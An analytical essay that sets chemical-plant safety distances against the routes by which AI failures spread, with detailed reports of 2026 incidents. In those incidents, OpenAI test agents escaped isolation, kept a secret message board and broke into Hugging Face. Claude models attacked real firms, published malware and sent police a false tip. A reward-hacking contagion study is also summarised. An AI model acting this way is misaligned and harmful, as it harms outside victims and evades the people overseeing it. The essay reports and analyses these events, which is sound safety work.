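The provisions on distance cost very little by comparison. Under the 2024 rule, companies that reject siting recommendations from their own hazard reviews must explain why in the plans they file. EPA expects that removing this requirement would save about $42,000 a year nationwide, and that its changes to the community warning rules would save about $300,000. Cost is therefore a weak reason for dropping these provisions, although EPA may be right that some of the paperwork achieves little.

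Neighbours would also find it harder to learn whether they live near a hazard. According to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, companies would no longer have to give the public hazard information on request. People would have to use an EPA website, which would lose its map and be searchable only by county or facility name. A resident who does not know a plant's name, or who lives just across a county line from it, could easily miss it. Industry groups have long worried that wider access to hazard information would help attackers.

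EPA extended the public comment period to 11 May 2026 and appears not to have issued a final rule by early December. The Office of Management and Budget still lists the proposal (RIN 2050-AH37) at the proposed-rule stage. Earthjustice, an environmental law group that opposes the change, described it as a proposal in late September in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

Forecasts differ on when EPA will issue a final rule. In August, the law firm Spencer Fane expected one before the end of the year (*EPA proposes significant revisions to risk management program regulations*, 2026). J. J. Keller's *EPA releases 2026 regulatory agenda* (2026) gives January 2027, but under an entry for a "Section 610" review, which concerns effects on small businesses, so the date may not refer to this proposal. The 2024 rule remains in force for now. Several of the duties EPA wants to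 change are due to begin in May 2027 (Duvall, Lanham and colleagues, *RMP Rulemaking Redux Again*, 2026).

### Leaving or staying indoors

After a sudden release, people near the plant have very little time. In a wind of 2 metres per second, gas travels 1 km in about eight minutes and 5 km in 42 minutes. Before it arrives, the plant's staff have to notice the leak and raise the alarm, officials have to decide what to do, and residents, who may be asleep if it is night, have to hear the warning and act on it.

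Staying indoors is often the better choice when a cloud is close and will pass quickly, because outdoor air takes time to leak into a building. If the concentration outside stays constant, the concentration inside is roughly

C_in = C_out · (1 − e^(−λt))

where

- C_in is the concentration indoors;
- C_out is the concentration outdoors;
- t is the time since the cloud arrived, in hours;
- λ ("lambda") is the number of times per hour that enough outdoor air enters to fill the building;
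- e is the usual 2.718.

Averaging this over the time the cloud takes to pass gives the amount of gas a person breathes indoors, as a share of what they would have breathed outside. The table assumes half an air change per hour for a modern house with its windows shut, and five for a draughty hut.

| Time the cloud takes to pass | Modern house | Draughty hut |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 12% | 63% |
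| 90 minutes | 30% | 87% |
| 5 hours | 63% | 96% |

These are illustrations, since real buildings vary widely and walls and furniture absorb some gases. Sheltering also works only if people stop at the right time. Gas remains in the house after the cloud has passed, and in this simple model a person who keeps the windows shut eventually breathes in as much as someone who stood outside throughout. People need to be told promptly when to open the windows and go out.

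Evacuation is better than sheltering indoors when there are hours of warning, when a leak may last a long time, or when a tank may explode. Officials can also combine the two. On 8 September 2026, an orange plume rose from a chemical factory in La Habra, near Los Angeles. Xinhua's *Chemical leak at Southern California factory prompts evacuations* (2026) reports that nearby residents sheltered indoors and that the fire department set up a 1-mile (1.6 km) evacuation zone. Crews stopped the leak, the plume dispersed and the evacuation order ended the same afternoon.

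People at Bhopal had no such guidance. The plant's public siren sounded only briefly at first, and residents did not know which gas had escaped or how to protect themselves. Many fled on foot. Running makes people breathe much more air. Those who walked downwind stayed in the gas, because even a light wind of 2 metres per second is faster than walking pace.

Moving across the wind would have been safer. In the simple plume model, a person 1 km from the plant who walked 190 metres sideways from the centre would have breathed about a seventh of the concentration. But the real cloud was wider and kept shifting, and people could not see its edges in the dark. A wet cloth over the nose and mouth might have helped, because liquid water breaks down MIC. Judging by the table, staying indoors would have done little to protect families in flimsy huts. Better warnings would probably have saved many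 people farther away, but those beside the boundary would have had to live somewhere else to be safe.

### The evacuation near Los Angeles in May 2026

On 21 May 2026, a tank at GKN Aerospace's aircraft window factory in Garden Grove, in greater Los Angeles, began to overheat after a valve in its cooling system failed. NOAA's *Release of Methyl Methacrylate; Garden Grove, California* (2026) puts the contents at about 6,500 gallons (25,000 litres) of methyl methacrylate, a flammable liquid that irritates the lungs. The liquid weighed roughly 23 tonnes, more than half as much as the methyl isocyanate that escaped at Bhopal, though methyl methacrylate is far less toxic.

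Officials first set a precautionary zone of 1,000 feet (300 metres), according to *Mass evacuations in the tens of thousands as a chemical tank*, published by the international fire-service association CTIF. They later widened it until the orders covered about 50,000 people. Insurance Journal's *California Officials Lift Evacuation Orders for Residents Near Damaged Chemical Tank* (2026) reports that firefighters sprayed the tank with water and a crack that formed by chance relieved the pressure. The chemical then cooled and solidified. Most people went home over the weekend and the following Monday, and the last 16,000 could return on Tuesday night, five days after the emergency began.

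The tank never exploded or spilled, and there were no reports of serious injuries among residents. One woman who lived near the factory told reporters she had a rash, tingling lips and a sore throat for a few hours. Health officials said no fumes had escaped, but the county fire authority said the tank had vented vapours on the Thursday (Raby and Funk, 2026, *Southern California chemical tank at risk of exploding as 40,000 residents*), so her account is plausible.

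The evacuation was a sensible precaution, but it is not evidence of lives saved, because the feared accident did not happen. It was also incomplete. Several thousand of the roughly 40,000 people then under orders refused to go, the local police chief said in Newswav's *Tens of thousands ordered to evacuate in California over leaking chemical*. A woman from nearby Anaheim told the city council that many of her neighbours had been too poor to leave.

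Angry residents also asked why such a chemical was in a crowded area. *Garden Grove Chemical Crisis Enters Third Day, Tank on Path to* (Hews, 2026) reproduced a fire authority map that placed homes and part of the area around a primary school inside the expected blast damage zones. EPA's programme did not require a worst-case analysis for this tank because methyl methacrylate is not on its list of chemicals.

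On the day the last orders ended, a chemical tank at a paper mill in Washington state imploded, killing at least one worker and injuring nine other people, Insurance Journal reports. Buffer zones and evacuation plans for neighbours do little to protect workers next to the tank.

### Do these measures save lives?

Evidence on these measures comes from comparing accidents, because randomized experiments aren't possible. In January 2005, two trains collided at about 2:40 a.m. in Graniteville, a small mill town in South Carolina, and released around 54 tonnes of chlorine. Nine people died, whereas the Bhopal leak, also at night, killed thousands with less gas. The death toll in Graniteville was lower partly because chlorine is less toxic than methyl isocyanate (MIC), the gas released at Bhopal, and probably also because far fewer people lived within range. Buffer zones around factories would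 not have helped, since the chlorine was on a train passing through the town.

In 1979 a train carrying chlorine and propane derailed in Mississauga, near Toronto, prompting the largest evacuation of its kind in Canada. More than 200,000 people left their homes, some for nearly a week, and nobody died. But burning propane carried much of the chlorine high into the air, so the death toll might have been low even if everyone had stayed.

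National totals are harder to interpret. Since 2004, according to Earthjustice, companies in EPA's programme have reported accidents in which 113 people died, 20,150 were injured or sought medical treatment, and 764,019 had to evacuate or shelter. About 38 people evacuated or sheltered for every one who was injured or sought treatment. Evacuation and sheltering may have prevented many injuries, or officials may usually include people who were never in much danger.

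The best evidence for buffer zones comes from Bhopal, where three quarters of the hospital patients Misra described came from within 1 km of the factory. Clearing everything within that distance would take only about 3 square kilometres. Clearing everything within 5 km would take 79 square kilometres, which few cities could spare. It therefore makes sense to keep the nearest land empty and rely on warnings and shelter farther out, where the gas is thinner and people have more time to react.

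### How safety distances disappear

A plant may start with plenty of empty land around it and lose that buffer as the city grows. The fertiliser factory that exploded in Toulouse, France, in 2001, killing 31 people, opened in the 1920s on the edge of the city, which then spread around it. People have good reasons to settle near a plant, where land is often cheap and close to jobs. In 2003 France passed a law that lets the authorities buy out or expropriate the homes most at risk near its most hazardous sites. This can restore some of the lost distance, but the public and the companies have to pay for it.

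Most planning rules avoid this expense by leaving existing buildings alone. HSE gives no retrospective advice on projects that a planning authority has already decided, and its main aim is to stop the number of people at risk from growing. In the United States, a factory that predates a zoning change can usually keep operating as before. These rules work best around new plants on open land and least well around old plants that already have thousands of neighbours, where the danger is greatest.

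Rules have to protect the distance between a plant and nearby homes, because nobody has much reason to protect it alone. The plant benefits from empty land that it often does not own, while the owners of that land can make money by building on it. Each new house adds only a few people to the number at risk, so refusing any one of them looks unreasonable. HSE accepts one or two houses even in the inner zone because they barely increase the number of people in danger, but fifty approvals of two houses each would add a hundred homes. HSE also advises planning authorities to watch for developers who split a large project into small applications.

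## By what routes does an AI failure spread?

A safety distance works against a gas leak because air dilutes the gas before it reaches the nearest houses. Files and commands don't weaken as they travel, and optical fibre can carry them halfway around the world in about a tenth of a second. Factors other than distance therefore limit an AI failure, and they differ between the five main routes by which it can spread.

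| Route | What carries the failure | What it needs | Evidence in AI so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared flaw | The same weights or update in every copy | Many copies in use, and a trigger that reaches them together | Observed with mild effects; a mass failure of critical services is only an argument |
| Remote action | An agent's commands over a network | A connection, and a system at the other end that accepts the commands | Observed in 2026 |
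| Copied weights | The model file | Someone with enough chips to run it | Publication is routine; theft of a leading closed model is only an argument |
| Spread between agents | Messages and shared records | Agents that build on each other's work | Observed in experiments |
| Misuse | Access to the same capability | People who want to do harm, and victims with weak defences | Observed |

### A flaw in every copy

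A flaw in a model's weights can cause a common-mode failure, in which many units fail together because they share one flaw.

Suppose that 10,000 copies of an AI system are running and each has a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, an average of 100 copies will fail each day (10,000 × 0.01). The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the average, is √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10. Nearly every day would have between 70 and 130 failures, and a day with 200 would practically never happen.

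Now suppose that the copies share a single flaw, so that each day there is a 1% chance that all 10,000 fail and a 99% chance that none do. The average is still 100 failures a day, but the standard deviation is 10,000 × √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 995.

The shared flaw is more dangerous than independent failures, but a buyer who looked only at the averages would miss the difference. Suppose the copies answer emergency calls, and the call centres keep enough staff in reserve to take over from 300 of them. That reserve is always large enough if the copies fail independently, but if they share the flaw, the reserve staff are idle for about three months on average and then have to replace 10,000 copies at once.

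The location of an AI's copies matters much less than whether they can all fail for the same reason. The calculation does not include distance, so spreading the copies over five continents would change neither standard deviation. Chemical plants can also share flaws, such as a badly designed valve, but each valve still has to fail in its own plant, and the resulting cloud reaches only that plant's neighbours.

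Real copies fall somewhere between the two extremes. The standard deviation is then

√(n · p · (1 − p) · (1 + (n − 1) · ρ))

where

- n is the number of copies;
- p is the chance that any one of them fails;
- ρ ("rho") is the correlation between the failures of any two copies, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together.

| Correlation | Average failures per day | Standard deviation |
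|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

An engineer comparing two copies would hardly notice a correlation of 0.01 between their failures, yet it makes the standard deviation ten times larger. Independent failures average out as more copies are added, much as a gas thins in a larger volume of air, but correlated failures do not.

Copies of an AI system that share a flaw may fail on different days because they receive different inputs. If the flaw shows up only when a customer asks a rare kind of question, and such questions arrive at random, the failures will look independent even though they have one cause. The failures coincide when something reaches all the copies at once, such as an update, questions about a major news event, or the same input from an attacker.

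The best-known common-mode failure in ordinary software happened on 19 July 2024, when an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed its customers' Windows computers. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* (2024) attributes the crashes to a defect in a single content update, not a cyberattack, and says Mac and Linux machines were unaffected. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows machines. The effects were worldwide because so many airlines, hospitals and banks had bought the same product.

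CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. The update did not affect computers that were switched off during that time, even those next to one that crashed. The failure had enormous reach, but most owners lost only working time. Recovery was nearly complete but took days because staff had to repair many of the machines by hand.

AI has already had a milder failure of this kind. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It reached users around the world almost at once, and OpenAI began to withdraw it a few days later. AI has not failed in many hospitals or power companies at the same time, and the case for expecting such a failure rests on precedents such as the CrowdStrike outage.

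### Do models from different companies fail independently?

Customers could try to protect themselves by using models from several companies. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) credits the formal theory for this idea to Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed in 2021 that a shared decision rule can look best to each user and still leave society worse off than a mixture of independent judges would. But different companies' models are less varied than one would expect from their brand names.

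*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. In a second dataset, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures, which suggests that errors could become more correlated as models improve.

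Two models can agree on a wrong answer without sharing a flaw, because some wrong answers are especially plausible. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to account for this using 38 models and ten benchmarks. They estimated expected agreement from each model's error rate and how often the other models chose each wrong answer to a question. On their scale, 0 means no more agreement than expected and 1 means the most agreement possible.

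They also measured how similar two models are by how well a program could compress their writing together, since shared patterns take up less space. The most similar pairs averaged 0.167 on the agreement scale, and the least similar averaged 0.086. Using less similar models seems to help, but even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected. The correction is useful for finding causes but less useful to a hospital, which loses its second opinion whenever both of its models make the same mistake, whether or not that mistake was a tempting one.

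*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how much it helps to consult more than one AI model. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made forecasts on 568 questions, and the correlations between their errors averaged 0.77, with a range of 0.74 to 0.82. At the average correlation, combining the three forecasts into a mean reduces the variance of the error by only 15%, compared with 67% for three independent forecasters of equal skill. The three models together are therefore equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical correlation of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research on other questions, which may explain part of the difference.

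Programs written by AI also share faults. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote the same missile-defence software and made many of the same mistakes. They replaced the programmers with AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the agents' programs passed the entry test. In a million test cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same case 429 times, when about 115 would be expected if their faults were independent. Many of the shared faults came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification that every agent worked from.

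Redundancy still helped. A single program failed on 387 cases on average, but a majority vote among three failed on 131, and 11,844 of the 17,296 possible trios never failed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a less encouraging study by Nogueira and colleagues. Across 224 problems and twelve models, a vote among five programs achieved less than half of the improvement that independent faults would have allowed.

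When models make correlated judgments, a person can also face the same error in different places. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers filling the same kind of job, each of which interviews its top quarter of applicants. If the employers ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would get no interview anywhere. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these applicants were presumably poor matches whom any sensible employer would reject, so not all of the 20% were rejected in error. But an applicant whom the models wrongly reject would gain little by applying in another city.

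### An agent acting on distant systems

An AI agent can act on a distant computer only if it has a network connection to that computer and the computer accepts its commands, either because someone has given the agent permission or because the computer has a security weakness.

Self-spreading programs show how far software can travel under these conditions. In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer. According to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (FAI, 2026), he only wanted to gauge the size of the network, but a bug made the program overwhelm the machines it reached. *The Morris Worm* (FBI, 2018) estimates that the program hit 6,000 of the roughly 60,000 computers then on the internet within 24 hours.

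Purdue cyberTAP's *Do you know what the Morris worm is?* (2024) adds that the infected machines ran the Berkeley Unix operating system. The worm could spread from an infected machine to a vulnerable one across the country without infecting a computer in the same room that ran other software. It slowed machines but did not destroy their files.

The NotPetya malware did far more damage in June 2017. Attackers released it through an update to popular Ukrainian accounting software, and the American and British governments blamed the Russian military. Ukraine was the main target, but the malware spread to more than 60 countries through multinational companies whose Ukrainian offices were connected to the rest of their networks. It made data unrecoverable. The shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and put its losses at $250 million to $300 million. The White House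 estimated the total damage at more than $10 billion.

Maersk could rebuild its network because one copy of some essential records survived in its Ghana office, which a power cut had disconnected from the network. Many offices just as far from Ukraine lost their copies.

AI agents could get past some of the barriers that stopped these programs. A worm carries a fixed set of methods, so unfamiliar software stops it, whereas an agent can try others. But the Morris worm was small enough to run on every machine it entered, while a frontier model needs specialised chips that most computers lack. An agent that breaks into one of those computers will usually still be running in the data centre where it started, so disconnecting that data centre would stop it.

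AI systems have already acted remotely. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means. FAI quotes Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, who called the break-in by OpenAI's agents at the company Hugging Face the "most consequential hack" since the Morris worm. Given what the later NotPetya attack cost, his claim makes more sense as a judgment about what the break-in may lead to than about the damage it did.

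### Weights that run elsewhere

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A connection of one gigabit per second can send that file anywhere in a little over two hours. Running the model is harder because the weights have to fit into fast memory, which takes roughly ten data-centre chips. Anyone with a large enough disk can therefore keep the file, but far fewer people can run it at full speed without renting chips.

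In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) contrasts AI models, which spread cheaply once someone has released the weights, with nuclear fission, which requires rare materials and complex infrastructure. He also argues that safety incidents can now spread around the world in hours. That speed is more plausible for a faulty update, which runs as soon as it arrives, than for a model file.

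Companies regularly publish model weights, and the published models are not far behind the closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compared scores on an index of general ability. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China. A closed model on public sale had first reached its score 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Kimi's weights came out on 4 November, and it has grown daily since then because no better open-weight model has appeared. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

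How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the ability measured. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, finds a longer lag in cybersecurity. These estimates all start from a closed model's release, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

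The lag measures how soon people can download a model of similar ability, not how fast one faulty model spreads. Kimi has its own weights and flaws. The distinction matters less for dangerous abilities. If a closed model acquires one, defenders may have only three to seven months before an open-weight model has it too, unless open-weight developers hold back or find a way to remove the ability.

Someone who stole a model's weights could spread them without waiting for the developer to release them. The nearest precedent is a leak in March 2023, when the weights of LLaMA, which Meta had shared only with approved researchers, appeared on a public download site about a week after Meta announced the model. But Meta was already sending the weights to many outsiders, and LLaMA was not the most capable model of its day. There appears to be no public case of an outsider stealing the weights of a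 leading closed model, or of a model copying its own weights and running beyond its developer's control. The argument that either could happen is that anyone with access to a file can easily copy it.

### Behaviour that passes between agents

AI agents often work in teams, reading each other's messages and building on each other's files. If one agent behaves badly, the others can copy it, even if their weights do not change.

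*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments, whose designs and predictions were recorded in advance. They involved about 20,000 agents, counting an agent again for each round it took part in. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests of its code was faulty and always failed correct programs. The instructions forbade special code to get past the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it wrote such code and passed the faulty test.

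Only 7% of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In one experiment, Vaid varied what agents saw in a shared record of their teammates' work. Seeing a single cheat that the automated check had accepted raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% in one OpenAI model, from 9% to 86% in another, and from 17% to 58% in a third.

Catching the cheat did not fully stop it from spreading. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it went on to cheat.

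Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. He planted one agent that cheated in every round and 64 that stayed honest. When the honest agents kept silent, the share of the other agents that cheated on one problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share was 12% after three rounds. Overall, 44% of the agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

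These last two figures alone do not prove contagion, because the agents' own choices determined which of them had cheating neighbours. The smaller experiments are better evidence of cause, since Vaid controlled what each agent saw.

None of the 3,055 agents that worked on a second problem in the networks cheated, so some tasks seem much more prone to cheating than others. The networks ran on a single OpenAI model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which Vaid tested separately, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

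Cheating carried over most strongly within a single conversation. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. The rate was 39% when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes. This suggests that the learned behaviour fades when agents lose the earlier conversation, although a permanent shared memory might preserve it.

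Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a faulty test. No one knows how often such behaviour starts and spreads among agents working in companies. The nearest real case may be the break-in at Hugging Face. According to FAI, OpenAI's agents had exchanged messages on message boards before the break-in.

### The same capability in many hands

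Misuse can spread even when its victims have no connection to one another. People in different countries can use the same model, or their own copies of it, to attack whomever they choose. Unlike a leak from a chemical plant's tank, which can start in only one place, misuse can begin wherever someone has a motive and access to a capable model.

*Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a wave of such attacks. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the agency had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and that organisations in several sectors were affected. Attackers were combining widely available hacking software with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. As late as 22 September, Martin had written that software makers were issuing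 patches at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared.

The agency found that AI made attackers faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that they exploited no new weaknesses. Ordinary good practice could have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin's report gives no number for the rise. The attacks were also noisy and easy to detect, so they may be overrepresented among the attacks that defenders notice. The agency warned that future tools might be quieter.

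Misuse becomes harder to stop when it combines with other routes. A company can close the account of a customer who uses its model to attack people, but it can't cut off someone who has downloaded the weights. Shared flaws also help attackers, because a request that gets past one copy's safeguards will often get past those of all the others, and whoever discovers it can tell people anywhere. Victims have more control over their own weaknesses. In the attacks that the British agency described, routine security maintenance would have protected a company much more than its location.

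## How far did the AI incidents of 2026 reach, and what damage did they do?

The largest known AI incident of 2026 began as a test at OpenAI. In July, about 700 of the company's AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. They took passwords, private code and test files, but injured nobody. The fullest accounts are OpenAI's August technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

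### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could attack software. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells, and the other was a research model of about the same size, which it had trained to be very persistent and did not plan to release. In the test, called ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve text hidden there. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that protect its commercial products so that it could see the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately, in isolated environments.

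Some of the tasks were impossible, and 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any of OpenAI's models, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Agents stuck on these tasks began leaving notes for one another on a shared internal service, which became a message board. METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board between 8 and 13 July, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. The agents on the board posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Some agents also got out of their isolated environment and onto the internet, where they searched for anything connected with the test, and Hugging Face was likely to have such material.

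METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how the test would be scored, not to steal the answers. They had already worked out how to generate the hidden text, but after reading a paper about the test, they inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores. Some agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably outside their task. OpenAI quotes one that called it "arguably unauthorized" but added that the goal was still a solution.

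Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own commands on 41 Hugging Face servers and collected passwords and keys from machines in four cloud regions. They went from running code on one machine to administering several clusters of servers in less than 13 hours. They downloaded four private code repositories and, from one user's account, a 731-megabyte file belonging to another security test. They also took over software that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and stored stolen material in someone's account at a company that OpenAI does not name. One agent altered private Hugging Face code, but the change never reached a product.

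Hugging Face found the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether the attacker had affected its data. Agents set off OpenAI's own alarm only on 19 July, by attacking the company's internal network. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face passwords among files the agents had stored. They contacted Hugging Face, whose investigators had already found the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Hugging Face therefore learned that OpenAI's agents were responsible nine days after the intrusion began.

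OpenAI made its role in the incident public on 21 July. It first disclosed the agents' secret message board in a conference talk on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). FAI, the think tank whose essay compares the incident to the Morris worm, writes that the truth emerged weeks later in that talk. This is too harsh about OpenAI's role, which was already public by then.

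According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI had earlier chances to stop the agents. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and found cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but those on call advised that it did not need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed the shared service. Repairing it also wiped the message board. OpenAI resumed the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new board by the next day.

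The incidents did modest damage. Hugging Face could replace stolen passwords, and had replaced two before OpenAI called. Copying is harder to undo, and an agent copied some rows of a private dataset into a public one, where anyone could have read them until someone took them down. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data.

### Anthropic's four break-ins

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began searching the records of its own security tests. Within a day it had found three cases in which its Claude models had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes these cases. Anthropic contacted the victims on 27 July, and the two it could reach at first had not noticed the break-ins.

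An outside firm, Irregular, had built all the tests, which were exercises in retrieving hidden text from a fictional company's computers. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Unlike OpenAI's agents, these models therefore did not have to break out of anything to get online, and each model worked alone.

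In one exercise, the fictional target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs, and each time it recognised that the system was real and continued. The July report described stolen passwords and access to several hundred rows of a database. Anthropic's fuller assessment in September adds that the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, which makes this the clearest case of destruction among the four incidents.

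Claude Mythos 5 did more to reach strangers by writing a malicious software package and publishing it on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but by then 15 computers had run it. One belonged to a security company that routinely installs new packages to check them for malware. The model took passwords from that machine and used them to enter the company's database. Nothing in the exercise had mentioned this company, and the model had no information about it until the package ran there.

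An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it found evidence that the company was real. Anthropic then restarted the model many times from points in the record of that run, and in most of these new runs it continued the attack, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

Anthropic missed the fourth case in its first search. In January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abort its task. The company found this in August, then scanned roughly 481 million records of its models' activity and found nothing else as serious.

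Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it said that the break-ins were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models, which had apparently believed that they were in a simulation. It withdrew that explanation in September. Its researchers had edited the Mythos 5 record to make it clearer that the internet was real, but the model still attacked unless the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the break-ins to the models' tendency to explain away inconvenient evidence and their willingness to risk harm to finish a task. The company points out that the harm still required the open connection.

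On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was the first to report another case, which occurred during a test in which it had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations.

### False forms and other companies' models

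Claude also misbehaved in work unrelated to hacking. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists cases in which models exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed a fee or an access code to reach data, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and describes their real-world impact as minimal.

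The best-known case is a false tip about a murder. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model, was making up tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. One page, from the Philadelphia police, asked for information about an unsolved killing. The model filled in the form with a claim to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had forbidden the model to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to send forms.

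Anthropic found Claude's false tip about an unsolved Philadelphia homicide in its own logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). The company told the police nine days later. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (2026) reports that the police had marked the message as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. The tip therefore probably wasted nobody's time, but the police were right to call the delay "unacceptable", because a more convincing tip could have misdirected a murder inquiry for more than two months before anyone warned them.

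According to Martin, models from Meta and Google also reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026.

### Wide reach, limited damage

The cases with the fullest accounts compare as follows.

| Origin | Systems reached | Time to detection | Harm done | Reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents in a security test, July | 41 Hugging Face servers, a Modal customer's software, an account at a third company | Hugging Face: five days at most; OpenAI: nine days | Stolen passwords, private code and data | Partly: Hugging Face replaced passwords, but nobody can undo the copying |
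| Claude Opus 4.7 in a security test | One company | Found 24 July; earliest of the three July cases was in April | Stolen passwords and user data, deleted records | Anthropic was working on repairs with the victims it had reached |
| Claude Mythos 5 in a security test | 15 computers, then a security company's database | Found 24 July | Malware run, passwords stolen | PyPI removed the package in about an hour; the theft stands |
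| Anthropic research model in a security test | One company's application | Found 24 July | Unauthorised access | The model stopped on its own |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 in a security test, January | Outside organisations' systems | About seven months | Unauthorised access | Anthropic told the victims |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 on random web pages, July | A police website | 72 days, plus nine to tell the police | A false tip in police records | Spam filter stopped it |

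Distance had nothing to do with who was harmed. One victim shared a name with an invented company, another installed new software automatically, and the Philadelphia police owned a page that a program picked at random. A resident of Bhopal could have known that the chemical plant was nearby, but these organisations had no reason to think an AI test could affect them.

The AI incidents crossed easily from one organisation to another, but they did not reach many organisations. The agents ran code on 41 servers at Hugging Face, and the malicious package ran on 15 computers. The faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024 affected 8.5 million computers. None of the AI incidents is known to have injured anyone, while the gas at Bhopal killed thousands within days. The AI models broke into computers that held code, data and messages, and no one has reported that they accessed a machine whose failure could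 hurt someone.

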